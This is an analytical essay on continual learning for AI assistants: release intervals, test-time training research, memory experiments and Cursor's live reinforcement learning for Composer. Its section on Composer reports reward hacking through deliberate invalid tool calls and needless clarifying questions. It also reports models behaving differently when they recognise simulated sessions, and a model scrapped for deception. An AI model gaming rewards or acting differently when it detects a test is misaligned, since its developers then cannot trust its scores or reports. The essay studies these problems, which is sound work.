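Real buyers can move much faster than this. A firm that tries two assistants side by side and finds one 12% better may buy the better one, and if most firms did that, most of the market would switch in a few rounds. Firms may also stay with a worse product because moving their records is a nuisance.

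### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

The two-month case is closer to recent practice than the six-month one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, about ten weeks apart on average. It then released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November.

In 2026 some intervals were even shorter. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026), a newsletter from the end of September, describes OpenAI launching GPT-6 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 twice between June and November, or about once every two and a half months. At an interval of one week, the first term of the invasion condition is under 0.002, so the case for an adaptive model depends almost entirely on local knowledge.

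Companies have reasons not to release new models even faster. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) lists the computing, engineering work and operational risk that come with retraining too often. Developers can also decide to slow down. According to Last Week in AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said before the September releases that the company would pace its development of the most advanced models. Faster AI research might speed up releases by making each new version quicker to build.

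A model can have old knowledge even if new versions come out often, because a developer has to stop collecting training text some time before release. Two versions released a week apart may have learned from much the same text. If a fixed model's knowledge is already six months old on its first day, the left side of the invasion condition grows by 0.7 × 0.02 × 6, or 0.084. In the case with good notes and two months between versions, this raises the left side from 0.044 to 0.128, which is enough for the adaptive model to spread. A fixed model that can search the web loses much less, because it can look up the new mileage rate.

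The toy model also favours the adaptive model by setting its lag *t* to zero. New versions bring better abilities as well as newer facts. Fable 5.2's jump on the Remote Labor Index, for instance, did not come from knowing more recent news. An assistant built on an older model would miss such improvements until its developer moved it to the new one. If that took up to a year while the fixed model was replaced every two months, the first term would be −0.07. The adaptive model would then fall short even against poor notes, by 0.08 to 0.10. The early models that Javed expects to do worse than existing ones would be in this position.

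### Inheritance through usage logs

Kozielska and Weissing's foragers pass on none of what they learned. A fixed AI model doesn't learn from its use, but lessons from that use can still go into the next version, because the developer builds it with the help of usage logs, which record what customers asked, what the model did and how it turned out.

*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose failures in real conversations become training examples, each with a corrected answer. A few kinds of failure, such as repeated requests to be handed over to someone else, recur so often that they would otherwise make up most of the training. The developers therefore keep at most two examples of each typical case of these failures, but they keep every distinct example of errors that combine several faults.

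The company's procedures change while the logs build up, so the examples come from several versions of its policy. *CARE* doesn't update the old examples. Each contains the policy in force at the time and a corrected answer that follows it. The model therefore learns to follow whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one that the company will soon replace. A bookkeeping model trained this way would get better at following a line about van fuel, while the line itself would stay in the joinery firm's notes.

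Developers can use logs to test models as well as to train them. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, with identifying details removed, and said the model made about half as many errors as its predecessor.

This weakens the case for adaptive models, because some knowledge that looks local is common. If logs from thousands of small builders show that many of them charge fuel to jobs, the developer can train the next version to check for this from the first day. Suppose half of the local share becomes general knowledge in this way, so that *s* falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and *g* rises to 0.85. With two months between versions and poor notes, the left side of the invasion condition drops from 0.164 to 0.092, and the adaptive model no longer spreads. The developer can't use logs in this way for a rule that only one firm has, or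 for customers whose contracts forbid it to use their data.

The adaptive model also loses learning when its base model is replaced, since a layer of weights trained for one base model doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose the layer starts from nothing with each new version and takes two months of corrections to climb steadily to 0.8 of the local knowledge. With a new version every six months, it supplies 0.67 of that knowledge on average. With a new version every two months, it supplies only 0.4, because the next version arrives just as the layer has finished learning.

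In this case, both kinds of assistant get their general knowledge from the same base model, so only the second term of the condition matters. When the alternative is poor notes, that term is 0.11 with a new release every six months, just above the cost, and 0.03 with one every two months, well below it. Faster releases can therefore remove an adaptive model's advantage by shortening its life, much as learning was less likely to evolve in short-lived foragers. The developer could avoid this by retraining the layer from stored corrections before each release, but that adds to the cost and requires keeping the logs.

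Notes survive a replacement more easily, though not always intact. *MemShift* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that has worked out a list of its user's important contacts from calendar records. Moving the assistant to a new model, or exporting the list to another company's product, can make the list wrong or put it at risk even though no calendar record has changed.

### Rivals who copy and developers who plan

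The invasion condition assumes that each assistant's value doesn't depend on what else is being sold. In a real market, other developers would soon copy a learning feature that won customers. Laland (2004) compares animals that find things out for themselves with animals that copy others. Copiers do better while they are rare, because most of the animals around them have put in the effort to get accurate information. Copying becomes less valuable as it becomes more common.

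This could mean that each AI company waits for another to pay for the research. An adaptive model might then arrive late even though customers would prefer it to a fixed one. If a company did release a successful one, rivals could copy the feature into products that already have millions of users, so it would spread faster than the replicator equation predicts.

*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that learners can also do worse than rivals that never learn. Five players choose between two actions, and each player scores a point for every other player who chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random, they average two points a round. If four of them instead learn from their scores while the fifth always picks the second action, the learners shift towards the first action until they pick the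 second only a third of the time. The fifth player then averages about 2.67 points a round.

A purchasing agent that learned from experience might be exploited in a similar way by a sales agent that never gave a discount. This hardly matters for the joinery firm's accounts, because the right entry for a fuel receipt doesn't depend on how anyone else behaves. It could matter for negotiating, pricing or trading, where the toy model's estimate of the value of learning would then be too high.

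Another difference is that natural selection can only act on types that exist, while developers can plan ahead and reject a model before any customer sees it. Last Week in AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testers found more deception and a tendency to go ahead without asking permission. An adaptive model worth 0.84 to customers might never reach them if its developer expected safety problems. A developer might also launch an adaptive model at a loss, with a value below 0.748, hoping that *c* would fall.

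### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Factory data provide a partial check on this reasoning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models learn from sensor data to predict when machines will need maintenance. New configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in use, so a model had to learn the new ones without forgetting the others.

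The study compared continual learning methods with several alternatives, including training the existing model further on new data with no protection against forgetting, and using a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, and their cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower.

Bosch's problem combines the two kinds of variation. New configurations appear over time, but the old ones remain in production, so the configurations also differ from each other as customers with different needs do. One model that kept learning did better than 25 specialist models, presumably because the machines have a lot in common. Two firms with opposite rules about van fuel would gain less from sharing a model.

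The result also depends on there being too much data to keep and retrain on repeatedly, which would often not be the case in office work. Industrial machines often produce that much data, so the manufacturer cannot build a replacement model in the usual way. Text takes up far less room, so a developer that is allowed to keep a firm's corrections can train a new model on the old and new ones together. The Bosch study is therefore better evidence for continual learning where logs are too large to keep than for a bookkeeping assistant whose developer has all the logs.

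Notes have also been hard to retrieve reliably at Bosch. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports that an earlier tool for searching the company's maintenance documents had an average retrieval accuracy of only 61.5%. Senior engineers' written advice does little to help a junior engineer if the software brings up the wrong page.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested software that watches a robot and predicts whether it is about to fail. On the first task, before anything had changed, a monitor that kept learning did worse than one that stayed fixed, with an average score of 0.56 compared with 0.62. On recordings of real robots, the learning monitor ranked likely failures better than the fixed one after the task or the robot's control software had changed without warning. But in deployment, task changes are usually known, so a monitor can start afresh when they happen. The learning monitor was ahead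 of one that did this by only 0.044.

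## Whether learning works better in notes or in weights

The toy model uses invented figures for how much an assistant learns about a firm through notes or through weights. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the real gap between the two, though mostly for small models and short series of tasks.

### One step of test-time training

Test-time training updates a model's weights while someone is using the model. As in ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats with the new weights. Test-time training usually changes only a small share of them.

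Write θ for the weights that may change, *x* for the new material, ℓ for the error and η for the step size. Then

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; *x*)

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error rises as each weight increases.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant has one adjustable weight, its score for charging the joinery firm's fuel to a job. The weight starts at 0.2, and the right score is 1. The error, measured as the squared difference, is 0.64, and its slope is 2 × (0.2 − 1), or −1.6. With a step size of 0.25, one corrected receipt moves the weight up by 0.4 to 0.6, and the error falls to 0.16. A second corrected receipt moves the weight to 0.8. The assistant is now more likely to choose the right account without reading a note about it.

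Long documents are convenient for research on test-time training because the right answer is always the next word, so nobody has to supply it. In bookkeeping, a model gets the right answer only when somebody corrects a mistake.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built test-time training into the model to help it handle long texts. In a Transformer, the standard kind of language model, each token can draw on every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *Titans* lets each token draw directly on only a recent stretch of text and stores older material in the weights of a small extra network, the memory. For each token, the model produces a key and a value, which work roughly like a folder's label and its contents. The memory's weights then change so that the key brings back the value. They change more when the token is surprising,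 meaning that the memory's output was far from the value.

The full update also keeps track of recent surprise and lets old material fade. If *M* is the memory's weights and *S* is the surprise, then at token *t*

*S*ₜ = β*S*ₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The β term carries some of the previous surprise forward, because the sentences after a surprising event often matter too. The α term makes the memory fade, which leaves room for new material. During ordinary training, the model learns to set α, β and η for each token.

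In the fuel example, the weight had just risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the plain rule, the next receipt would raise it by another 0.2, to 0.8. If half of the last surprise carries over, that adds 0.2 more. If a tenth of the memory also fades, the new weight is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 0.94.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. On language and common-sense tests, its best versions averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a Transformer of the same size. In one test, the models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. The best version of Titans found it 95.2% of the time, while three rival designs that also compress old text never did. In a harder test, the answer depended on facts scattered through a very long document. After training on that kind of task, Titans did better than both GPT-4 and a model about 70 times its size that could search the document.

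All of this happens within one long text. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, says that typically "no persistent learning or skill acquisition carries over" once the memory is cleared, and therefore uses the term "test time memorization". Titans changes weights during use, but as tested it is an alternative to a longer session, so the joinery firm would still need its notes file to carry what was learned over to Tuesday.

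A developer could save the memory's weights instead of clearing them. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tested whether the model would then learn anything from continued updating. Google had not published its code, so they built their own small version. The memory helped when they trained it with the rest of the model. On film recommendations, for example, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below the score of an established method. They then froze everything except the memory and let it keep updating on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse.

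Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the frozen part of the model may not be able to use a memory that changes while it stays fixed. Their version also fell short of Google's published results on another task, so a better-tuned one might learn more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a memory module will make a fixed model learn on the job.

### Nested Learning and HOPE

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, went further and let most of the model change. They describe a Transformer as updating at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other, responds to every new token, while its other layers never change after training. Their HOPE model adds speeds in between, using a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. The fast blocks learn new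 material quickly but soon lose it, and the slow ones keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what a fast block has lost. HOPE also has a memory like the one in Titans, but this one adjusts its own update rule as it reads.

The team trained two versions of HOPE from scratch, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger version averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a Transformer. After training on the task with scattered facts, HOPE still did well on documents of 10 million tokens. Transformers were better at recalling exact details from shorter texts, scoring 67.3% to HOPE's 41.9% on one test.

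A further experiment comes closer to learning on the job. The team took existing Llama 3 models, with about three billion and eight billion weights, replaced their unchanging layers with blocks that update at several speeds, and trained them further. The models then had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text supplied during the test. An ordinary model translated much worse after studying the languages one after the other than after studying each alone. The version with three extra speeds did almost as well after studying both in turn as the ordinary model did after studying just one. This is good evidence that updating at several speeds reduces forgetting.

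Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was already around and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view, people still feed such systems neatly packaged data and have to arrange the algorithms carefully to decide which parts should change and when. The translation experiment illustrates his point. The researchers chose the languages, prepared the lessons and set the test, so the experiment did not show whether HOPE could detect that it couldn't read Manchu or find a grammar by itself. A job can require that kind of initiative, as when a new bookkeeper has to notice that the firm does something unusual before asking about it.

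Others doubted that the results would hold for large models. The roboticist Chris Paxton said that HOPE seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The Llama experiments used larger models, but these were still small. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that HOPE would also be harder to serve than Titans because almost all of its weights can change in each session. The essay also reports that Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models.

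When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the first author of both papers, how far his results went towards continual learning, he said they might be enough, "but I doubt that". The Nested Learning paper says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new material. That statement accepts Liu's point about forgetting but does not address his complaint that people have to find the problems and the data.

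*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that training on human examples and simulated workplaces can never cover everything a model will meet in use. It proposes combining notes and weights. The system should extract lessons from use in a form like notes, train them into the weights, redeploy the updated model and repeat. Wider use would then provide more to learn from, as in Patel's pooling argument. Developers would no longer have to prepare the data, but users would still decide what the model works on.

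### Better prediction without recall

The results for Titans and HOPE come largely from tests of predicting text and finding facts in text the model has just read. Researchers often measure prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Perplexity* whether a model whose perplexity has fallen can use what it has read once the text is no longer available.

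The researchers invented access codes, so that no model could already know them, and gave each model one sentence containing a code. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. One step of training changed a small added layer of weights. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, in different words, and after a delay.

When the three models had to write the code themselves, they got it right in none of the 48 tests per model. They had still learned by the usual measure, because they predicted the original sentence better and gave the right code a higher probability. A training step can double that probability, from one in a thousand to one in 500, and the model will still write something else. Smaller tests with preferences, corrections and procedures had the same result.

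With a stronger update, the smallest model did give the right code 72.9% of the time when asked directly and 54.2% when the question was reworded. However, the share of unrelated questions on which its behaviour stayed intact fell from 97.9% to 9.7%, another case of catastrophic forgetting. An office manager who taught an assistant the fuel rule this way might find that it could no longer handle wages.

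Notes did much better than weight training in the easy version of the task. A simple search found the right sentence and the model answered correctly in all 48 cases. Notes also handled corrections well. When a code changed and the software replaced the old note, the model gave only the new code in 68 of 72 cases and both codes in the other four. After one step of weight training, it did not give either code in any of the 72 cases.

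But in harder versions, the search never ranked the right note first. It failed in all 48 attempts when the store also contained misleading sentences worded like the question, and in all 24 attempts when the store held both old and current versions of a fact. A firm's notes would have the second problem unless the software deleted outdated rules.

A single training step is a crude method, and Song and colleagues accept that better ones may pass their tests. Mixing old material into the training, as with the dentist's bills, might protect the unrelated answers. Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory, and found that most of the evidence did not show that a fact or preference stated once would change a model's later behaviour. Many of the papers never claimed this, so it would be a mistake to treat their results as evidence that a product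 could remember its customers.

### How much past experience helps a fixed model

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can learn through memory alone, without changing their weights. They gave models a series of tasks, told them after each one whether they had succeeded, and let them store the experience. They compared more than ten ways of storing and using these experiences on ten sets of tasks, including science questions, competition mathematics, software tool use and simulated household jobs.

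Without memory, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 on the tasks that needed only one answer. The best method, which was also one of the simplest, raised this to 0.59. It saves a record of each attempt and its outcome, then shows the model the most similar records when a new task arrives. A more elaborate method, in which the agent also reorganises its memory as it works, reached 0.58. Four other methods did worse than no memory, averaging between 0.48 and 0.52. One of these was Agent Workflow Memory, whose results also declined with experience in the StepLearn experiments.

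The benefit depended on the task. With the simple method, Claude's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 0.55 to 0.70, and its accuracy with software tools rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Its score on the 2024 competition mathematics problems stayed at 0.17. Past attempts probably help most when the next task resembles them, and competition problems are meant to be new.

Wei and colleagues did not train any weights, so their results can't show whether the same experience would have been worth more there.

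### Notes, weights and both on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) made that comparison using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings. The agent had to fix 22 faults in xarray, a Python library; do 21 file-handling jobs in a set of simulated apps; make 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory; and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. The tasks in each setting share an environment, so what the agent learns on one can help with the next.

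The agent made 16 separate attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made further attempts to gain experience, and moved on to a different task. Every score therefore reflects what the agent had learned from earlier tasks, whereas the gains at the simulated bank appeared when tasks were repeated. The researchers tested each method on five random orderings of the tasks.

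Their external memory was very simple. The software saved whole transcripts of past attempts and their outcomes, and put up to 75,776 tokens of them in the model's context. It did not summarise or search them. One version kept only successful attempts, and another also kept failures. When the space ran out, the software either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones.

For learning in weights, they trained a small added layer in one of two ways. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares attempts at the same task. If four of the 16 attempts succeed and each success scores 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to how far each score is from the average (0.75 for a success, 0.25 for a failure). If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The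 other method, SDPO, gives the model a hint, which is either a successful attempt or the feedback from a failed one, and trains the model to respond without the hint more as it does with it.

The table shows average success rates. The rows with transcripts use the version that did best overall, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| What carries over between tasks | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
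|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Transcripts | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Transcripts and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Transcripts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Transcripts alone raised the average by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the better kind of weight training. Even a few transcripts could help a lot. In the version that also kept transcripts of failures and stopped adding more when full, the agent working on xarray ended up with transcripts from only about three earlier tasks, but its success rate was 35.6%, compared with 13.4% without them.

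Weight training compared best with transcripts on the database tasks, where GRPO scored 0.4 points higher, a gap well within the variation between runs. The database setting had about twice as many tasks as the others, which gave the training longer to take effect. It also had more earlier tasks than the memory could hold. In the versions that kept failures as well as successes, the agent reached the last task with transcripts from only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier ones.

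Combining transcripts with weight training gave the highest average, but only 2.2 points above transcripts alone, and it lowered the result in the apps. Training with GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing transcripts. The gain was most consistent in the version that kept failures and stopped adding transcripts when full. There it averaged 6.3 points, and GRPO helped in all 20 combinations of setting and task order, compared with 13 or 14 in each of the other three versions. Training with SDPO raised the average in two versions and lowered it in two. On two larger sets of tasks, each run in a single order, adding GRPO to transcripts gained 6.4 and 4.3 points.

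The experiment trained the model's weights under conditions that few workplaces could match. With GRPO, the agent made 32 attempts at every task, or about 700 for the 22 faults in xarray, and an automatic grader marked all of them. The joinery firm, by contrast, files each receipt once. A transcript can be useful after one success, whereas GRPO needs several attempts with different results. The agent that used only transcripts also made 32 attempts per task, but it could probably have managed with fewer. However, it had to read up to 75,776 extra tokens on every attempt, and the researchers did not ensure that the methods used equal amounts of compute.

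In an experiment by Fallah and colleagues, however, weight updates beat in-context learning at following deliberately difficult instructions. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite this result, along with WHALE, a system that alternates between improving an agent's software and training its weights. WHALE's developers found that either the software or the weights can be the limiting factor, depending on the field.

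### Skipped checks

The agents' actions suggest why the two kinds of learning can help each other. Agents spent much less time exploring when they had transcripts to read. In the apps, they almost stopped looking up instructions because they could copy the steps that had worked before. But they also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first.

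One of the app tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and request the shares from the other three. In one attempt the paper describes, the agent with transcripts found the right people but asked each for $31.25, then submitted its work without checking. The agent that had also received GRPO training calculated the correct share of $29.75 and checked all three requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, compared with ten for the agent with transcripts alone.

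Across the settings, GRPO made agents check their work more often without making them look up things they already knew. This training rewards whatever led to success, so it can correct a shortcut that the transcripts encourage. But more checking did not always lead to more success. In the last database task of one run, the agent with transcripts and GRPO always ran a query before submitting but passed only twice in 16 attempts, while the agent with SDPO never ran one and passed six times.

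The researchers also retested some of the finished agents on tasks the agents had already seen, using their transcripts and trained weights together and separately. On xarray, one agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both, 32.1% with only the weights, and 23.6% with only the transcripts. In the apps, transcripts alone preserved most of the benefit, while the trained weights alone did worse than the original model. So the weights held some lessons that no longer depended on the text, but their usefulness varied greatly between environments.

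Checking a payment request before submitting it is useful to almost every customer, so a developer could train that habit into the next generation of a fixed model. The case for adaptive models would be stronger if the trained weights had mainly learned habits that suit only one setting. When tested in other settings, the weights sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, which suggests that they had learned both general habits and habits specific to the setting they were trained in.

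### What the results imply for adaptive models

These figures allow a rough check on the invasion condition, under which an adaptive model spreads only if it learns enough more than notes supply to cover its extra cost. Without learning, the Qwen agent failed in 71.2% of attempts. Transcripts recovered 29% of that shortfall, GRPO alone 12%, and the two together 32%. If these shares stand in for local knowledge, then *r* is 0.29 for a fixed model with notes, and *k* is 0.32 for an adaptive model that keeps notes as well. With *s* at 0.3, the second term of the condition is

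0.3 × (0.32 − 0.29) = 0.009

This term is far below the assumed penalty of 0.10, and below the 0.04 that better engineering might achieve. It is about 0.027 in the version of the transcripts where GRPO helped most. An adaptive model without notes would do worse than a fixed model with notes.

The check is crude, because many failures had nothing to do with local knowledge. If local knowledge could have prevented only half of them, both shares and the gap between them would double, but the term would still be only about 0.02. The conclusion would change only if weight training became several times more effective or notes became much less effective. Notes could do worse in a firm whose old and new rules are hard to tell apart, as in the access-code tests. A larger model might also change the result, but it could make better use of notes too, as Claude Sonnet 5 did at the simulated bank.

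The experiments leave out most of the work people want a model to learn on the job. The series in the November comparison had 21 to 44 tasks in their main runs, while an employee might do thousands in a year. A memory that works well with 20 transcripts may not work with 2,000. Small gains from updating the weights might add up over thousands of tasks, but so might the damage from forgetting. The environments also stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show which agent would cope better if a firm changed its accounting software partway through.

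The lack of an automatic grader could matter even more. Every task in the comparison had one, but Patel would have to judge each video himself, and he can't watch 32 versions of every cut. Saved examples might be enough for a model to copy his taste, but training on a few hundred of his choices might work better, because taste may be closer to a habit than to a fact. A test would give the same past edits to an assistant that saves them as notes and to one that trains on them, then have an editor judge the results months later without knowing which was which.

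## What developers have released and what customers have rewarded

Few workplaces have the automatic graders and repeated attempts that the weight-training experiments relied on, but a company with enough users can get a rough substitute by watching what they do with its model's output. The makers of Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, sell a model they train this way.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

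Cursor offers other companies' models and also its own, Composer. Like most coding models, Composer first practises in simulated programming sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), explain that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. They therefore continue the reinforcement learning (RL) on real sessions after release. They first did this with Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, and then with Composer. Each round has five steps:

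1. People use the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond to its work. One round uses billions of tokens.
2. The software turns these responses into rewards, based on signs that a user was happy or unhappy with the result.
3. Training uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
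5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to customers who use its "Auto" setting.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because users' reactions to one version are less useful for training a later version that behaves differently. Each update also needs a large batch of sessions, because reactions are a noisy guide to quality. A programmer may delete good code after a change of plan, or keep bad code without noticing the problem.

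Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped to build the training system, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview from May 2026, that the engineers send the servers only the changes to the weights from one training step to the next. Many weights stay the same, so the changes can be about a twentieth of the size of the full model. The servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

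Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and 80 of every 100 edits had stayed before, about 82 would stay afterwards.

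Testing a claim about selection requires comparing two products that differ mainly in whether they learned from use, and this comparison comes close. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from real users, because the same amount of extra practice in simulation might also have helped. The largest change was in speed, and users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

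Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the same interview that learning from live use was still "pretty inefficient". In simulation, a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts, but a real user sees only one. A bad attempt in live use also annoys a customer, whereas in simulation it just wastes some computing power. The model has to be good before live training starts, because otherwise nobody would use it enough to provide feedback. Dzhulgakov described the live training as a welcome extra.

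Cassano expects the interval between versions to grow again. Cursor usually has the user's reaction to a short edit from Composer within an hour, but when an agent works alone all afternoon, Cursor gets no reaction until the evening. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer twice found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

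Suppose, for example, that success scored 1 point and failure scored −1. If Composer had a one-in-five chance of completing a task, a real attempt would score −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8). A broken call would score 0, because Cursor discarded the example. Training therefore favoured broken calls whenever the chance of success was below a half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

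The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Programmers want a model to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward did not limit how often Composer asked, and it would have edited less and less if nobody had intervened. Cursor's staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

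Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Some evidence supports this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, in simulated training, the model had to rebuild features removed from a program, and in one case it recovered a deleted piece from a leftover cache file. Cassano said that models sometimes recognise a simulated session and try tricks there that they don't use with customers.

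But users' reactions do not reveal every problem. Cursor found through its own monitoring that its model was asking too many questions, and a user who gets a polite question has no particular reason to complain. Many of the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o liked it.

### One model for the whole user base

Cursor's loop trains Composer on data from across its user base, and everyone who uses a given checkpoint gets the same weights. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning might get a new checkpoint by the evening, but that correction is a tiny part of the data used to train it.

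This can work against customers with unusual preferences. Suppose 5% of firms want a comment above every function and the other 95% dislike it. If approval adds 1 point and disapproval subtracts 1, writing the comments scores 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.9 on average, so training discourages them. Composer can still follow the minority's style if their existing code contains such comments, but any fixed model can learn from context in the same way.

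Cursor said in March that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A version that trained on one firm's sessions would be much closer to on-the-job learning. But each round of training uses so much data that probably only firms with a lot of programmers would produce enough sessions.

### Whether later versions kept the loop

After Cursor launched Composer 2 in the spring of 2026, Cassano said the company was still updating the model and releasing a new version every few hours. However, most of the training happened before release. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. That training also taught Composer to summarise its own work when it ran out of space, by penalising summaries that lost important information. Patel had complained about this kind of loss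 in 2025.

It is less clear whether Cursor continued live training after that. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training on 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, and training with hints, much like SDPO. The announcement doesn't mention live training, but this is only weak evidence that Cursor stopped, because launch announcements mostly describe work done before the launch.

Use of the product still shapes later models, but more slowly. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, and the two companies trained Grok 4.5 together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how programmers work and interact with agents. Training on this usage data also risks making test results less reliable. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the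 training data and gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, one of the tests Cursor had used to check Composer's updates.

xAI, the company behind Grok, claimed that Grok 4.2 would improve every week. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that the model was learning by itself. Cursor improved Composer several times a day by training, testing and replacing a shared model, and xAI could do the same once a week. To establish more, xAI would have to say what changed each week, and publish scores on the same test for successive versions and for a version that it had left alone.

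Grok's later releases look like ordinary new model generations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and versions 4.6 and 4.7 followed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the latest improvements to a larger base model and a longer training run on problems that take many hours, but does not describe any weekly learning from users.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

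Chatbot companies have mostly put their effort into external memory. The table shows the main steps for ChatGPT and Claude.

| Date | Product | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT | OpenAI begins testing a list of saved facts |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved facts reach free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | Answers can also draw on all of a user's past chats |
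| August 2025 | Claude | Some paying users can ask Claude to look up past chats |
| September to October 2025 | Claude | Memory carries over between chats, first for Team and Enterprise users, then for Pro and Max |
| March 2026 | Claude | Free users get memory |
| May 2026 | Claude agents | A scheduled process, "dreaming", reorganises agents' notes |
| Mid-2026 | ChatGPT | A new version of OpenAI's own "dreaming" takes over most of the work of memory |

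The first version of ChatGPT's memory was much like the joinery firm's notes file. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a teacher with 25 pupils who likes 50-minute lessons, and ChatGPT uses these facts when helping to plan lessons. It saved such facts during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date, so a user who had once mentioned being in Singapore might still get suggestions for dinner there long after going home.

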